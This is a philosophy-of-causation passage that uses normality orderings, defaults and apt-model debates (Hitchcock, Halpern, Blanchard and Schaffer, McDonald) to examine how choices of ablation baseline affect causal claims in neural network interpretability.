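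A network needs some input to run, so even if the prompt is regarded as a disturbance, researchers cannot observe the undisturbed network by removing the prompt altogether. They could use an empty prompt, or one that contains only a start marker, and take the resulting value of each component as its baseline. But those values would be the network's response to one rather unusual prompt, and it is hard to see why that prompt should count as leaving the network alone.

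Gallow's other test for a default is to suppose an event away and see what comes to mind. If we suppose that the chef had not poisoned the food, we picture an ordinary meal. If we suppose that Ali, who is just standing about, were not just standing about, nothing in particular comes to mind, which Gallow takes as a sign that standing about is a default. Most of us would also picture nothing in particular if we supposed that an attention head had not produced the vector it did, so by this test every activation would look like a default. The more likely explanation is that the test relies on a familiarity with people and meals that nobody has with attention heads.

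Hitchcock's principle offers a more exact check, because it places a condition on the defaults of connected components: when a component's inputs are all at their defaults, its output should be too. Neither zero nor the mean generally passes. Take a neuron that adds a constant 1 to its input $a$ and turns negative results into zero:

$$n = \max(0, a + 1).$$

If zero is the default for both variables, a default input gives $n = 1$, which is deviant. Without the constant, $n = \max(0, a)$. If $a$ is $-2$ on half of the reference prompts and 2 on the other half, the mean of $a$ is 0 and the mean of $n$ is 1. But an input of 0 gives an output of 0, so the mean input does not produce the mean output.

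Hitchcock takes a failure of the principle as a sign that the model omits a deviant cause. This might explain the failure for the neuron with the added constant, if we count the constant as a hidden cause. It does not explain the failure for the other neuron, where no cause is missing and the gap arises entirely because averaging before a nonlinear step gives a different result from averaging after it. Hitchcock's definitions allow a range of values around the mean to count as default, but here the range for $n$ would have to extend from the mean of 1 down to 0, the lowest value the neuron can take.

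The activations on a single reference prompt fit together as defaults in any network, because the network computed them together and each component's value follows from the values before it. If we want defaults that fit together, this favours counterfactual ablation with a fixed partner prompt over zero or mean ablation. We still have to choose the prompt, and Gallow's light switch example suggests that sometimes there may be no right choice. The switch sends current down a left wire or a right wire, either of which lights the lamp, and neither position is more of a default than the other. A head that gives one output for "John" and another for "Mary" seems to be in the same situation.

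### Suppressing a token that nothing promoted

Bogus prevention has a counterpart in networks, because some components push tokens down. The circuit that completes the sentence about Mary and John includes heads that lower the logit of the name that other heads raise. Imagine a simpler network in which "John" always has a logit of 5, and the logit for "Mary" is

$$p - s.$$

Here $p$ is the output of a promoting head, which gives 8 on some prompts and 0 on others. $s$ is the output of a suppressing head, which gives 6 or 0. On the current prompt, the promoting head gives 0 and the suppressing head gives 6, so the logit for "Mary" is $-6$ and the network answers "John".

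The answer would have been "Mary" only if the promoter had been on and the suppressor off. Let $X$ be 1 if the promoter is off, $Y$ be 1 if the suppressor is on, and $Z$ be 1 if the answer is not "Mary". Then $Z = \max(X, Y)$, and all three equal 1. The suppressor corresponds to the bodyguard, and the promoter corresponds to the assassin who never acted.

In another network, which corresponds to the window example, "Mary" always has a logit of 5, and two heads each add 6 to the logit for "John". Either head alone would be enough for "John" to win. If $X$ and $Y$ now record whether each head is on, and $Z$ records whether the answer is "John", the equation is the same as before. Here both heads seem to have helped cause the answer, whereas the suppressor in the first network suppressed a token that would not have won anyway.

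To get these verdicts from Hitchcock's procedure, we need a default for the answer as well as for the heads. A network always outputs some token, so none of its possible answers counts as nothing happening. We could say that the default for any given token is not to be the answer, since the vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens and the network outputs only one. With that default, and zero as the default for each head, the procedure works as it did for the coffee and the window. But on prompts about Mary and John, the network nearly always outputs one of the two names, so it is less clear that "John" departs from a default.

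The measured effect also depends on the metric. Zeroing the suppressor cuts the lead of "John" over "Mary" from 11 points to 5 but leaves the answer unchanged, so a researcher who records only the answer would find no effect. The 6-point drop correctly describes what the head did to the logit, but it doesn't show that the head kept "Mary" from winning on this prompt.

The baseline also matters when a researcher replaces several components at once. Suppose the promoter is on for three quarters of the reference prompts, so that its mean is 6, and the suppressor is on for one prompt in twelve, so that its mean is 0.5. If we mean-ablate only the suppressor, "Mary" has a logit of $-0.5$ and still loses. Now suppose we test a proposed circuit by mean-ablating everything outside it, including the promoter. If the circuit contains the suppressor, the logit for "Mary" is $6 - 6 = 0$ and "John" wins.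 If the circuit also leaves out the suppressor, the logit is $6 - 0.5 = 5.5$ and "Mary" wins. The suppressor now looks essential, but only because mean ablation raised the promoter from 0 to 6. With zero as the baseline, the logit for "Mary" never rises above 0, and the suppressor looks unnecessary.

In this example, the zero baseline better explains the network's answer on this prompt. A researcher who wants to know why the network has a suppressor may learn more from the mean baseline, because "Mary" is a likely wrong answer on most of the reference prompts. Similarly, it makes sense for a bodyguard to add antidote to the coffee every morning if the coffee is usually poisoned.

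## Halpern and Hitchcock's normality ordering and degrees of causation

Hitchcock's defaults apply to one variable at a time, but an ablation puts a whole network into a new state. In the last example, the suppressing head looked essential or useless depending on what the promoting head was doing. Halpern and Hitchcock instead rank whole states by how normal they are. They add this ranking to Halpern and Pearl's 2005 definition of actual causation, though they think it would fit many other definitions of the same kind.

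### The Halpern–Pearl definition

The 2005 definition is looser than Halpern's 2015 version, since a contingency may also give variables values that they did not actually have. Let $u$ be the context, meaning the outside conditions that set the model running, and let $X = x$ be the candidate cause of an effect $\varphi$. ($X$ may be one variable or several.) Divide the variables inside the model into a set $Z$, which contains $X$ and whatever carries its influence to the effect, and a set $W$ of variables off to the side. Then $X = x$ is an actual cause of $\varphi$ if three conditions hold:

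- AC1: $X = x$ and $\varphi$ both actually happened.
- AC2: for some choice of $Z$ and $W$ there are values $x'$ and $w$ such that
  - (a) $[X \leftarrow x',\ W \leftarrow w]\ \neg\varphi$, and
  - (b) $[X \leftarrow x,\ W' \leftarrow w,\ Z' \leftarrow z^*]\ \varphi$ for every subset $W'$ of $W$ and every subset $Z'$ of $Z$.
- AC3: no smaller part of $X$ meets AC1 and AC2.

The square brackets contain interventions, the formula after them describes the result, and $z^*$ stands for actual values. Part (a) is the but-for test under a contingency, and the resulting state is the witness. Part (b) rules out cases where the contingency alone removes the effect. If $X$ keeps its actual value, the effect must still occur whether all or only part of the contingency is in force, even if variables on the path return to their actual values.

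Suppose an assassin poisons a drink ($A = 1$) while a backup stands ready ($R = 1$) to poison it if the assassin fails to. The backup's act is $B = (1 - A) \times R$, and the victim dies if either acts, so $D = \max(A, B)$. If we change only $A$, the victim still dies, because the backup acts. If we also hold $B$ at its actual value of 0, the victim lives, so the assassin's act is a cause. The backup's readiness makes a difference only if we stop the assassin. But if we stop the assassin and return $B$ to its actual value of 0, the victim lives even though the backup was ready. Part (b) therefore fails, and the readiness is not a cause.

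### Ranking worlds

Halpern and Hitchcock call an assignment of values to all the variables inside the model a world. A world may break the equations, as when an arsonist drops a match in the dry forest and nothing burns. An extended causal model is a triple

$$(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{F}, \succeq),$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ lists the variables and their possible values, $\mathcal{F}$ contains the equations, and $\succeq$ is the normality ordering. $s \succeq s'$ means that world $s$ is at least as normal as world $s'$, $s \succ s'$ that it is strictly more normal, and $s \equiv s'$ that the two are equally normal. The ordering is a partial preorder. Every world is at least as normal as itself, and the relation carries over from one pair to the next, but some pairs may have no ranking at all.

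Halpern and Hitchcock treat "default", "typical" and "normal" as related but different ideas, though the words are easily confused. A default is what we assume without further information. For example, we assume that a bird flies until we learn that it is a penguin. A typical feature is characteristic of a kind as well as common in it. "Normal" can describe what is at or near the statistical mode or mean, or prescribe what ought to happen. People easily shift between these two senses. Less than a century ago, schools often forced left-handed children to write with their right hands, apparently because most people do.

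In their formal work, Halpern and Hitchcock stipulate that variables have typical values and that some worlds are more normal than others. A world $s$ is more normal than a world $s'$ if some variables have more typical values in $s$ than in $s'$ and none has a less typical value. If each world has a more typical value for some variable, the two are usually incomparable.

The revised definition adds one requirement to part (a), which is that the witness must be at least as normal as the actual world:

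$$s_{X = x',\, W = w,\, u} \succeq s_u.$$

The idea comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller, who observed in 1986 that when people imagine an event going differently, they tend to change what was exceptional about it and leave the routine parts alone. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) gives the example of someone who leaves work at 5:30 as usual, meets unusually bad traffic and gets home ten minutes late. We blame the traffic, although leaving at 5:20 would also have helped.

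Halpern and Hitchcock also use the ordering to rank the causes that remain. A cause may have several witnesses, and they grade it by its most normal, or "best", witness. The more normal this witness is compared with the best witnesses of rival causes, the more willing they expect people to be to call the factor a cause. On this account, people who name a single factor as "the" cause are picking the highest-ranked one.

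### A match, and then a laboratory

Let $M$ be 1 if someone lights a match, $O$ be 1 if oxygen is present, and $F$ be 1 if there is a fire, with

$$F = \min(M, O).$$

All three are 1. The fire depends on both factors, so both are causes under the original definition. Writing worlds as $(M, O, F)$, the witness for the match is $(0, 1, 0)$, an ordinary room in which nobody lights anything. The witness for the oxygen is $(1, 0, 0)$, a lit match in a room without oxygen. In everyday life the ordering is

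$$(0,1,0) \succeq (1,1,1) \succ (1,0,0).$$

The match meets the new requirement, but the oxygen does not, because its witness is less normal than what actually happened, so it is not even a minor cause.

If the fire instead occurs in a laboratory chamber that normally contains no oxygen, the equation stays the same, but $O = 0$ is now the typical value. The world $(1, 0, 0)$ becomes more normal than the actual one, so the oxygen counts as a cause along with the match.

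The philosopher Jonathan Livengood suggested to Halpern and Hitchcock that the match might still be the primary cause in the laboratory, because it changes state and the oxygen does not. They reply that anyone who thinks so can treat the chamber's initial state as the default, which restores the everyday ordering. They do not say which ordering is right.

### The neighbour and the flowers

The same freedom lets them describe a disagreement among philosophers. A homeowner goes away in hot weather, the neighbour does not water her flowers, and the flowers die. Let $H$ be 1 if the weather is hot, $N$ be 1 if the neighbour waters, and $D$ be 1 if the flowers die:

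$$D = H \times (1 - N).$$

In the order $(H, N, D)$, the actual world is $(1, 0, 1)$. The witness for the heat is $(0, 0, 0)$, where the weather is cool, and the witness for the neighbour's omission is $(1, 1, 0)$, where the neighbour waters.

Philosophers accept the equation but disagree about whether the neighbour's failure to water the flowers is a cause. Helen Beebee and Michael Moore deny that omissions can be causes. David Lewis and Jonathan Schaffer hold that omissions like this one are genuine causes, while Phil Dowe and Ned Hall give them a secondary status. Sarah McGrath thinks it depends on whether the neighbour was supposed to water the flowers. Halpern and Hitchcock represent each view with its own normality ordering.

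| View | Ordering | The neighbour's omission |
|---|---|---|
| Beebee, Moore | $(0,0,0) \succ (1,0,1) \succ (1,1,0)$ | Not a cause |
| Dowe, Hall | $(0,0,0) \succ (1,1,0) \succeq (1,0,1)$ | A cause, but a worse one than the heat |
| Lewis, Schaffer | $(0,0,0) \equiv (1,1,0) \succeq (1,0,1)$ | As good a cause as the heat |
| McGrath | $(1,1,0) \succeq (1,0,1)$ only if the neighbour was supposed to water | A cause only if there was such a duty or expectation |

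To represent Lewis and Schaffer's view, Halpern and Hitchcock would also accept the ordering in the row above with a much smaller gap between the two witnesses. A preorder cannot record the size of a gap, so the table shows the limiting case.

Each view has problems. Beebee and Moore need a clear line between acting and not acting, but it is hard to say whether an action hero who survives poison gas by holding her breath is acting. If omissions are always causes, every other neighbour on the street also killed the flowers. McGrath avoids that result by appealing to duty, as Hart and Honoré did with the gardener, but the duty needs a source, such as a promise or a standing agreement between the neighbours. Livengood asked about a neighbour who had agreed to water the flowers but was known to be unreliable. Halpern and Hitchcock suspect that people would blame the neighbour just as much morally,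 but would shift some of the causal responsibility to the homeowner for choosing that neighbour.

The table shows that the four camps can agree on every counterfactual and still disagree about causes, but it gives no reason to prefer one camp. A researcher can't use this theory to choose an ablation baseline without first judging what is normal. The need for this judgement has also drawn objections to normality orderings.

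### Causes that fade along a chain

The grading does more than separate acts from omissions. In a legal example from Halpern and Hitchcock, a lit match aboard a ship ignites a cask of rum, the ship burns, the insurer Lloyd's takes a large loss, and an unstable insurance executive commits suicide. Each step needs a further condition: rum near the match, other flammable material near the rum, a policy with Lloyd's, and the executive's state of mind. Halpern and Hitchcock treat lighting the match and all four conditions as atypical.

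The death depends on the match only if all four conditions hold, so the witness for the match must include them. That witness is a strange world, but it is still more normal than the actual one because nobody lights the match. The witness for the insurer's loss needs only the unstable executive, and can leave out the match, the rum, the other material and the policy. The loss is therefore a much better cause of the death than the match is. Causation weakens along this chain because the longer the chain gets, the more unusual conditions it relies on. A long chain of ordinary steps need not weaken this way.

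Hana Chockler and Halpern's older measure, the degree of responsibility, is $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the number of other variables that must change before the outcome depends on the candidate. If eleven people vote unanimously, five others would have to switch before any one vote decided the result, so each voter has responsibility 1/6. This measure depends on the number of changes, whereas the normality ordering ranks the resulting worlds by how normal they are.

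### Equations and norms

In Halpern and Hitchcock's approach, the equations represent the objective patterns of dependence, and the ordering represents the norms and context that also affect causal judgements. They accept that this makes actual causation partly subjective and dependent on values, and think actual causation was never the right place to look for objectivity. They regard the egalitarian notion of cause as entirely appropriate at the level of the equations. Lewis counted both the patterns of dependence and actual causation as objective, and thought pragmatic factors affect only which causes we mention, whereas for Halpern and Hitchcock these factors help define actual causation.

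In Halpern and Hitchcock's model, the normality ordering does not affect which counterfactuals are true. They contrast this with the work of Menzies and of Franz Huber, in which it does. Huber (2013), in *Structural Equations and Beyond*, wants a single ranking both to represent normality and to determine which counterfactuals are true. A forest fire example shows the difficulty with using one ranking for both. Suppose $F = L$, so that there is a fire exactly when lightning strikes, and both have happened. The most typical world without a fire is one without lightning, so the ranking would suggest that putting out the fire would undo the lightning.

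Huber prevents this with two constraints. The first is that worlds that break the equations must be more distant than worlds that obey them, and a break early in the causal order counts for more than a later one. The second, which takes priority, is that worlds that keep the actual starting conditions must be closer than worlds that change them. The closest world without a fire is then one where lightning strikes and nothing burns, just as if someone had intervened on the fire. Huber proves that a ranking that meets both constraints agrees with the equations on every counterfactual that the structural approach can express. The ranking determines what is typical before it takes the actual conditions into account, and what would have happened after it does.

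The separate treatment is more convenient for neural networks because a given replacement value produces the same ablation result whether or not it counts as typical. The normality ordering can affect only what we conclude from that result.

### The world an intervention produces

Halpern had already tried ranking worlds with whole numbers in 2008. Worlds of rank 0 are reasonably likely, and higher ranks are less likely. Halpern considered requiring the witness to be strictly more normal than the actual world, but rejected this because of an election won by six votes to five. If all ways of voting are equally normal, the requirement would mean that no voter is a cause of the victory.

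Ranking worlds by number makes every pair comparable, which caused a problem in the example of the bodyguard's needless antidote. Halpern gave rank 1 to any world with either poison or antidote in the coffee but not both. As Huber points out, this makes the actual world and the witness equally normal, so the antidote passes the test that was supposed to exclude it. Halpern and Hitchcock's partial ordering avoids the problem by leaving the two worlds incomparable.

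A second difference between the versions matters more for ablation. Halpern describes a patient, Billy, in a hospital with 100 doctors. The hospital assigns doctor 1 to Billy, doctor 1 forgets, and nobody treats him. Why is doctor 37's failure to treat Billy not a cause of his staying ill? The ranks are as follows:

| World | Rank |
|---|---|
| No doctor has Billy as a patient, and none treats him | 0 |
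| The assigned doctor treats him | 1 |
| A doctor has the assignment, but nobody treats him | 2 |
| A different doctor treats him | 3 |

The actual world has rank 2. If doctor 1 had treated Billy, the rank would have been 1, so doctor 1's omission is a cause. If doctor 37 had treated him, the rank would have been 3, so doctor 37's omission is not a cause.

That is Halpern's verdict, but the 2008 wording does not quite imply it. It requires only that the changed values occur in *some* world that is no less normal than the actual one, and doctor 37 does treat Billy in a world of rank 1, where Billy is doctor 37's patient. The later version fixes this by assessing the specific world that the intervention produces, where Billy is still doctor 1's patient.

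### Averaging over witnesses

Both versions require that a suitable witness exist, and in a large model there may be exponentially many candidates to search. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, replace the search with an average. In their main example, a bank checks the credit of male applicants and rejects all women. Alice, who has bad credit, is rejected. Neither her gender nor her credit passes the but-for test, since a man with her credit would have failed the check, and a woman with good credit would still have been rejected. But if we hold fixed that Alice never failed a credit check and change only her gender, she gets the loan, so her gender was a cause and her credit was not.

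Urbaniak and colleagues' method, probabilistic causal impact, needs two distributions. It samples alternative values for a candidate cause from $\Delta$, and it samples from $\Gamma$ which variables to treat as candidates and which to hold at their actual values. The score is an average over samples from both. They prove that, under stated conditions, the score is positive exactly when the candidate is an actual cause in Halpern's sense. But if only a few rare choices reveal the dependence, averaging may obscure them or the sampling may miss them.

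The weights can also reflect normality. Suppose one person drops a match beside a fuel pump and starts a fire. Another drops a match two hundred feet away, where it sets a passing squirrel's tail alight, and the squirrel runs to the pumps. A test that checks only whether a witness exists gives the same result for both people. If $\Gamma$ gives little weight to freak circumstances, the second person gets a lower score.

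Resample ablation has a similar form, and its reference distribution corresponds to $\Delta$. But it has no counterpart to $\Gamma$, which would vary what the researcher holds fixed. When a researcher resamples one head, the reference distribution supplies the values to try for that head, while the other components either stay as they were or respond to the change.

### The patched network as a witness

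We can apply the ordering to a network by treating the values of all its components on a prompt as a world. The world after an ablation is then the candidate witness. This whole world must be at least as normal as the original one, so giving the ablated head a typical value is not enough.

Take two heads whose outputs, $a$ and $b$, always agree. Both are 4 on half of the reference prompts and $-4$ on the other half. The logit for "John" is always 5, and the logit for "Mary" is

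$$\max(0,\ b - a).$$

On every reference prompt this is 0, and the network answers "John". If we resample the first head on a prompt where both heads output 4, and draw $-4$, the logit for "Mary" rises to 8 and the answer flips. Each head's value is common, but the combination occurs on no reference prompt. If we order states by how often they occur, the witness is less normal than the original state, so this flip does not make the first head a cause of "John". Changing the second head to match does not make it a cause either, because the two heads then agree again and the network answers "John". As with doctor 37, the first head's new output is normal only alongside a different neighbour.

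Mean ablation sets $a$ to 0 in this example. "Mary" then has a logit of 4, so "John" is still the answer, but its lead falls from 5 to 1 because of the same mismatch. Halpern and Hitchcock's explanation of "normal" as the mode or mean does not help here either, since the mean is 0 and the common values are 4 and $-4$.

The result can be different if the neighbours were already atypical before the ablation, because the requirement compares the two states, and odd values that appear in both count equally against both. Suppose an unusual prompt gives many heads rare outputs, and the ablation moves one unrelated head from a rare output to a typical one. The new state is more normal than the old one, so the head can be a cause, though a low-ranking one, like the match aboard the ship. But if the prompt gives our two matched heads an output of 12 each, setting the first to 4 makes its own value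 more typical and also breaks its agreement with the second. The two states are then incomparable, so the ablation again supplies no suitable witness.

A stricter result follows from a rule that Halpern and Hitchcock (2012) propose in *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* for specifying normality orderings compactly. By default, a variable is typical when it has the value its equation gives, and atypical otherwise. An ordinary run of a network satisfies every equation, but an ablation breaks one unless the replacement value equals the original. Under this rule, the ablated state is therefore less normal than the original whatever the baseline, and no single-component ablation could show that anything was a cause. The problem does not arise for the match and the oxygen, because nothing inside that model determines their values.

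Halpern and Hitchcock allow exceptions to the rule when there is a specific reason. They make one for the backup assassin, because it is natural to imagine the backup doing nothing even when the equation implies that the backup would act. It is hard to think of a similar reason for an attention head. The ship example suggests another solution, since the best witness for the insurer's loss also changes the earlier events and so violates no equations. In a network, this means changing the prompt so that the head computes its new output itself. The witness is then an ordinary run on another prompt, such as the same sentence with other names.

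Part (b) of the definition now matters, because a change of prompt alters many components at once. It requires the answer "John" to return when the researcher puts the head's original output back into the run on the other prompt. This is counterfactual ablation with the two prompts swapped. The answer must also stay "John" when other components go back to their original values. Few single heads would pass, but the definition allows a set of components to be a cause together. The test may put the model in a quite abnormal mixed state. Halpern and Hitchcock's requirement permits this because it applies only to part (a).

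## The case for causal models without defaults

Hitchcock adds default values to the structural equations, and Halpern and Hitchcock add a ranking of whole states. Blanchard and Schaffer (2017) reject both additions in *Cause without Default*. When two stories share the same equations but seem to differ in what caused what, Blanchard and Schaffer suspect that one story has a bad model, and they would fix that model.

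Fischer, in *Causation and the Problem of Disagreement*, sets out Blanchard and Schaffer's three arguments against defaults. Defaults are unnecessary, because suitable models are enough to distinguish the stories in each puzzling pair. Defaults are also unclear, because the standards of normality can conflict, so they "come close to a free parameter" that a theorist can adjust to get the wanted result. Finally, defaults are psychologically implausible. If people single out the rule-breaker because of a bias, as Blanchard and Schaffer hold, then a theory that makes norms part of the concept of cause wrongly treats that bias as part of the concept.

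Nappo shares the complaint about unclarity and adds that a normality ordering predicts conflicting intuitions in cases where people's judgements are firm. But Nappo doesn't think better models are enough either, and concludes that no structural-equation theory of this kind can fully account for what causes what.

### The gardener and the queen

Without defaults, judgments about causes depend heavily on what makes a model apt, meaning suitable for reading off causes. It is generally accepted that the values of one variable must exclude each other and cover all the alternatives, and that different variables must stand for distinct things. An apple's being red depends on its being crimson, for example, but nobody would call that causation. Blanchard and Schaffer also require that a model leave out values "that we are not willing to take seriously".

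They use this requirement on the old problem of the unwatered flowers. Let $G$ be 1 if the gardener waters them, $Q$ be 1 if the Queen of England does, and $F$ be 1 if they live:

$$F = \max(G, Q).$$

$F$, $G$ and $Q$ are all actually 0. Changing either $G$ or $Q$ to 1 would save the flowers, so both omissions pass the but-for test. Halpern and Hitchcock could reply that a world in which the queen waters the flowers is less normal than the actual one. Blanchard and Schaffer instead delete $Q$, because nobody takes seriously the possibility that the queen would water them. That leaves $F = G$, and only the gardener's omission is a cause. The queen's absence becomes one of the conditions under which the equation holds, like the presence of oxygen in the forest fire model, which has no variable for it.

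### Adding the neutralised poison

For the king's coffee, they add a variable. With $X = 1$ for no poison, $Y = 1$ for antidote and $Z = 1$ for survival, the original equation was $Z = \max(X, Y)$. McDonald works through the repair. Let $N$ be 1 if the antidote neutralises some poison. Then

$$N = \min(1 - X,\ Y), \qquad Z = \max(X, N).$$

There was no poison to neutralise, so $N$ is actually 0. The antidote can now affect the king only through $N$. If we hold $X$ at 1, the king lives whatever the bodyguard does. If we set $X$ to 0, the antidote makes a difference, but then $N$ becomes 1 instead of its actual value of 0. Under McDonald's test, which comes from Hitchcock's earlier work, a contingency can't change what happened along the route from cause to effect, so the antidote is not a cause.

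The new equations also fit the story in which Suzy's rock arrives first, where $N$ represents whether Billy's rock hits. The bodyguard now corresponds to Billy, whose rock arrives too late.

The repair has a drawback. The assassin's restraint now corresponds to Suzy's throw, and it counts as a cause of the king's survival because he dies if we hold $N$ at 0 and add the poison. Halpern and Hitchcock could avoid this result by ranking the world with poison as less normal, but an egalitarian may be happy to accept it.

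### Which variables a model must include

Blanchard and Schaffer justify including $N$ by saying that an apt model must capture the "essential structure" of a situation, and they concede that this requirement is vague. A critic could object that they add a variable whenever they dislike a verdict, much as they accuse others of adjusting defaults.

McDonald replaces the vague idea with a definition, on which a variable $Y$ mediates between $X$ and $Z$ if $X$ appears in the equation for $Y$ and $Y$ appears in the equation for $Z$. $Y$ fully mediates if it replaces $X$ in the equation for $Z$. For example, Suzy's rock hitting the window fully mediates between her throw and the window breaking, because the throw makes no further difference once we know whether the rock hit. $Y$ partially mediates if $X$ stays in the equation for $Z$ alongside it, as $X$ does alongside $N$. Under McDonald's requirement,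 Evident Mediation, a model may omit full mediators but must include any event that would partially mediate if we added it.

Tests for causation hold some variables fixed while others change, and we can't hold fixed a variable that we left out of the model. Suppose Suzy throws a rock and breaks a bottle, but Billy would have thrown and broken it if she hadn't. Her throw counts as a cause of the bottle breaking only if the model has a variable for Billy's throw that we can hold at 0, meaning that he doesn't throw.

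Evident Mediation doesn't settle every case. Suppose the bodyguard accidentally spills antidote into the king's coffee. The assassin is obliged to poison the king but doesn't want to kill him, so he adds the poison only because he sees that the antidote will make it harmless. Several philosophers deny that the antidote caused the king's survival, since without it the assassin wouldn't have added the poison. Yet even in a model with a variable for neutralisation, the antidote counts as a cause, because if we hold the poison fixed and remove the antidote, the king dies. McDonald is inclined to accept this result, but grants that theories with defaults have an advantage for anyone who doesn't accept it.

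McDonald also admits that we would check for missing mediators partly by seeing whether the model matches our intuitions. This gives the modeller a good deal of freedom, though anyone who objects to a model must at least identify the missing variable.

### Verdicts that keep changing

Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, agrees that the extra variable arguably handles the coffee example better than normality does, but doesn't agree that we can drop normality. Halpern proves that extra variables can always replace a stricter clause in the 2005 definition (the one that checks partial contingencies), but doesn't prove that they can always replace normality, so there may be cases that adding variables can't fix.

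Adding a variable to a model can also change what counts as a cause. Suppose $A$ and $B$ are independent variables, both actually 1. Since $B$ doesn't depend on $A$, $A$ is not a cause of $B$. Now add a variable $C$, also actually 1, and let $B$ be 0 if $A$ and $C$ are both 0, and 1 otherwise. As long as we don't intervene on $C$, every counterfactual about $A$ and $B$ is the same as before. But $A$ now counts as a cause of $B$, because $B$ depends on $A$ if we set $C$ to 0.

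Next we add $D$, which copies $C$. Now $B$ is 0 if $A$, $C$ and $D$ are all 0, or if $A$ is 1 while $C$ and $D$ differ. To make $B$ depend on $A$, we again have to set $C$ and $D$ to 0. But the definition also requires $B$ to stay at 1 when $A$ is 1 and only part of this contingency holds. If $D$ is 0 and $C$ goes back to 1, they differ and $B$ is 0, so $A$ is no longer a cause. Halpern shows that we can keep adding variables this way forever, and the verdict changes with each one.

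Normality stops the alternation if a state in which a new variable departs from its equation is never as normal as the actual state. A single factor that isn't a cause then can't become one as the model grows. Halpern calls this assumption strong but often reasonable, since the variables we fail to mention usually have their expected values. Blanchard and Schaffer could instead refuse to take $C = 0$ seriously and so keep $C$ out of the model. The outcome would be the same, which suggests that seriousness and normality play much the same role here.

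### A definition that requires production

Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Productive Actual Causation*, try to get more out of the equations themselves. Their definition has three conditions:

- Some alternative value of the candidate would have changed the outcome, perhaps together with changes to other variables, none of them redundant. The other variables must be ones that switching the candidate to this value leaves as they were.
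- There is a path from the candidate to the outcome on which every intermediate variable changes too, and is itself a cause.
- If the candidate had taken the alternative value, that value would not have met the first two conditions.

In the three-variable model of the coffee, this definition counts the antidote as a cause. Lee and Bareinboim accept that result and call the contrary intuition pragmatic, saying the antidote seems redundant because we expect nobody to poison the coffee. But if we add $N$ to the model, their definition no longer counts the antidote as a cause. The only path from the antidote runs through $N$, and in the contingency with poison and no antidote, $N$ is 0, which is also its actual value. The second condition therefore fails, as it does for Billy when Suzy's rock arrives first.

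Under the definition, the spilled antidote also doesn't count as saving the king, because every other variable responds to the spill and so none may be held fixed. But without a variable for neutralisation, this story has the same equation as the one in which Billy throws only if Suzy doesn't, so Suzy's throw doesn't count as a cause either. Lee and Bareinboim suggest repairing this either by letting the outcome record whose rock broke the window, or by declaring Billy's decision a voluntary act and holding it fixed. The second repair brings back the special treatment that Hart and Honoré gave to voluntary acts.

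Their definition prevents the alternation Halpern described, in which the verdict on whether something is a cause keeps flipping as variables are added to the model. It does this without assuming anything about normality, though they leave open whether adding variables can ever change a verdict under their definition. They don't object to adding normality as a separate layer, which could then select the match rather than the oxygen as the cause of a fire.

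### Fischer's reply

Fischer grants that better models may resolve the problem of the isomorphic stories, but argues that normality still influences the choice of variables. To dismiss the queen's watering as unserious, we rely on ideas about what queens and gardeners are supposed to do. Suppose someone believes that watering is the queen's job and not the gardener's. Following Blanchard and Schaffer's rule, this person would leave out $G$ and conclude that only the queen's omission killed the flowers. In a model with defaults, the odd belief would affect only the final judgement about causes. Without defaults, it also removes from the model the true counterfactual that the flowers would have lived if the gardener had watered them.

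This matters most when people disagree about both norms and facts. Migrant deaths in the central Mediterranean rose between 2015 and 2016. The European border agency Frontex linked the rise to rescue missions near Libya, which it said encouraged riskier crossings. Forensic Oceanography, a research group in London, disputed that link and pointed to other factors, such as the supply of seaworthy boats. It also treated rescue at sea as the default and said European states had abandoned it in 2014. If each side models only the possibilities it takes seriously, a reader can't tell whether a variable is missing because it makes no difference or because that side refuses to consider changing it. Fischer would have both sides include every disputed variable and state their defaults separately.

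This defence of defaults is narrower than Halpern and Hitchcock's. Fischer even doubts their account of the neighbour who didn't water the flowers, which describes philosophers who deny that omissions are causes as people who consider absences normal. Those philosophers have a metaphysical reason for their view, and absences often aren't normal, since people, for example, breathe more often than they don't.

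Blanchard and Schaffer seem to have shown that the coffee example doesn't force us to adopt defaults. Their complaint that defaults are unclear is weaker, since it applies equally to serious possibilities. Their charge of bias is also awkward for them, because they explain our verdict on the queen by what we can't imagine, much as Hitchcock and Knobe explain the pen case by what we readily imagine. They could reply that an assistant leaving a pen alone is a serious possibility even if it seldom comes to mind. But then they have to say how far-fetched a possibility must be before a model may ignore it, and this looks like a judgment about normality that sorts possibilities into two groups instead of ranking them.

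### Accurate relative to what?

McDonald argues in *Apt Causal Models and the Relativity of Actual Causation* that even a model's accuracy depends on which possibilities are considered. Suppose Alice, a pigeon who pecks only at scarlet things, lives in the yard of a factory that makes only scarlet and cyan paint chips, and she pecks at a scarlet one. If the chip could only be one of the factory's colours, she would peck at it if it were red, because the only red the factory makes is scarlet. If the chip could be any colour, she might not, because it could be another shade of red. So a model with a single variable for whether the chip is red is accurate relative to the first set of possibilities but not the second.

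The choice of which possibilities to consider can change what caused what. The Prince of Wales agrees to water the queen's plant, eats biscuits instead, and the plant dies. Suppose the greenhouse is open only while the biscuits are out, and the tearoom is too far away for him to do both. Relative to those constraints, his eating biscuits caused the plant's death. If we allow that he could have done both, it didn't. McDonald concludes that causation is relative to a space of possibilities but is still real, since what causes what isn't up to us once we have chosen a space.

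### Stating the contrast in a network

This work suggests a way to do without a default state for components, although none of it is about ablation. A researcher can state the alternative value as part of the claim, as an egalitarian might, and use the requirements on apt models to decide which variables and values to consider.

McDonald's requirement about mediators is easier to apply in a network than in the palace example, because the network's code specifies every component and we don't need intuition to find the missing ones. An early head adds its output to the residual stream, which carries it to the final logits both directly and through the later components that read it. Those later components are partial mediators, so a causal model containing only the head and the logits isn't apt.

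But the requirement doesn't help with the network version of bogus prevention, where the logit for "Mary" was $p - s$ and the suppressing head gave 6 even though the promoting head gave 0. Neutralisation in the coffee example is a chemical reaction, separate from the adding of poison and antidote, but no component of the network computes whether a promotion has been cancelled. $N$ would therefore only redescribe $p$ and $s$, and an apt model's variables have to stand for distinct things. If the suppressing head instead read the stream and acted only after another head had promoted "Mary", its own output would serve as $N$, and would be 0 on this prompt.

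### Excluding values the network never reaches

An activation that never occurs on natural inputs is an obvious candidate for an unserious value. If a head's output lies between 3 and 8 on every prompt in a large sample, a researcher might treat an output of 0 like the queen's watering can and leave it out of the model.

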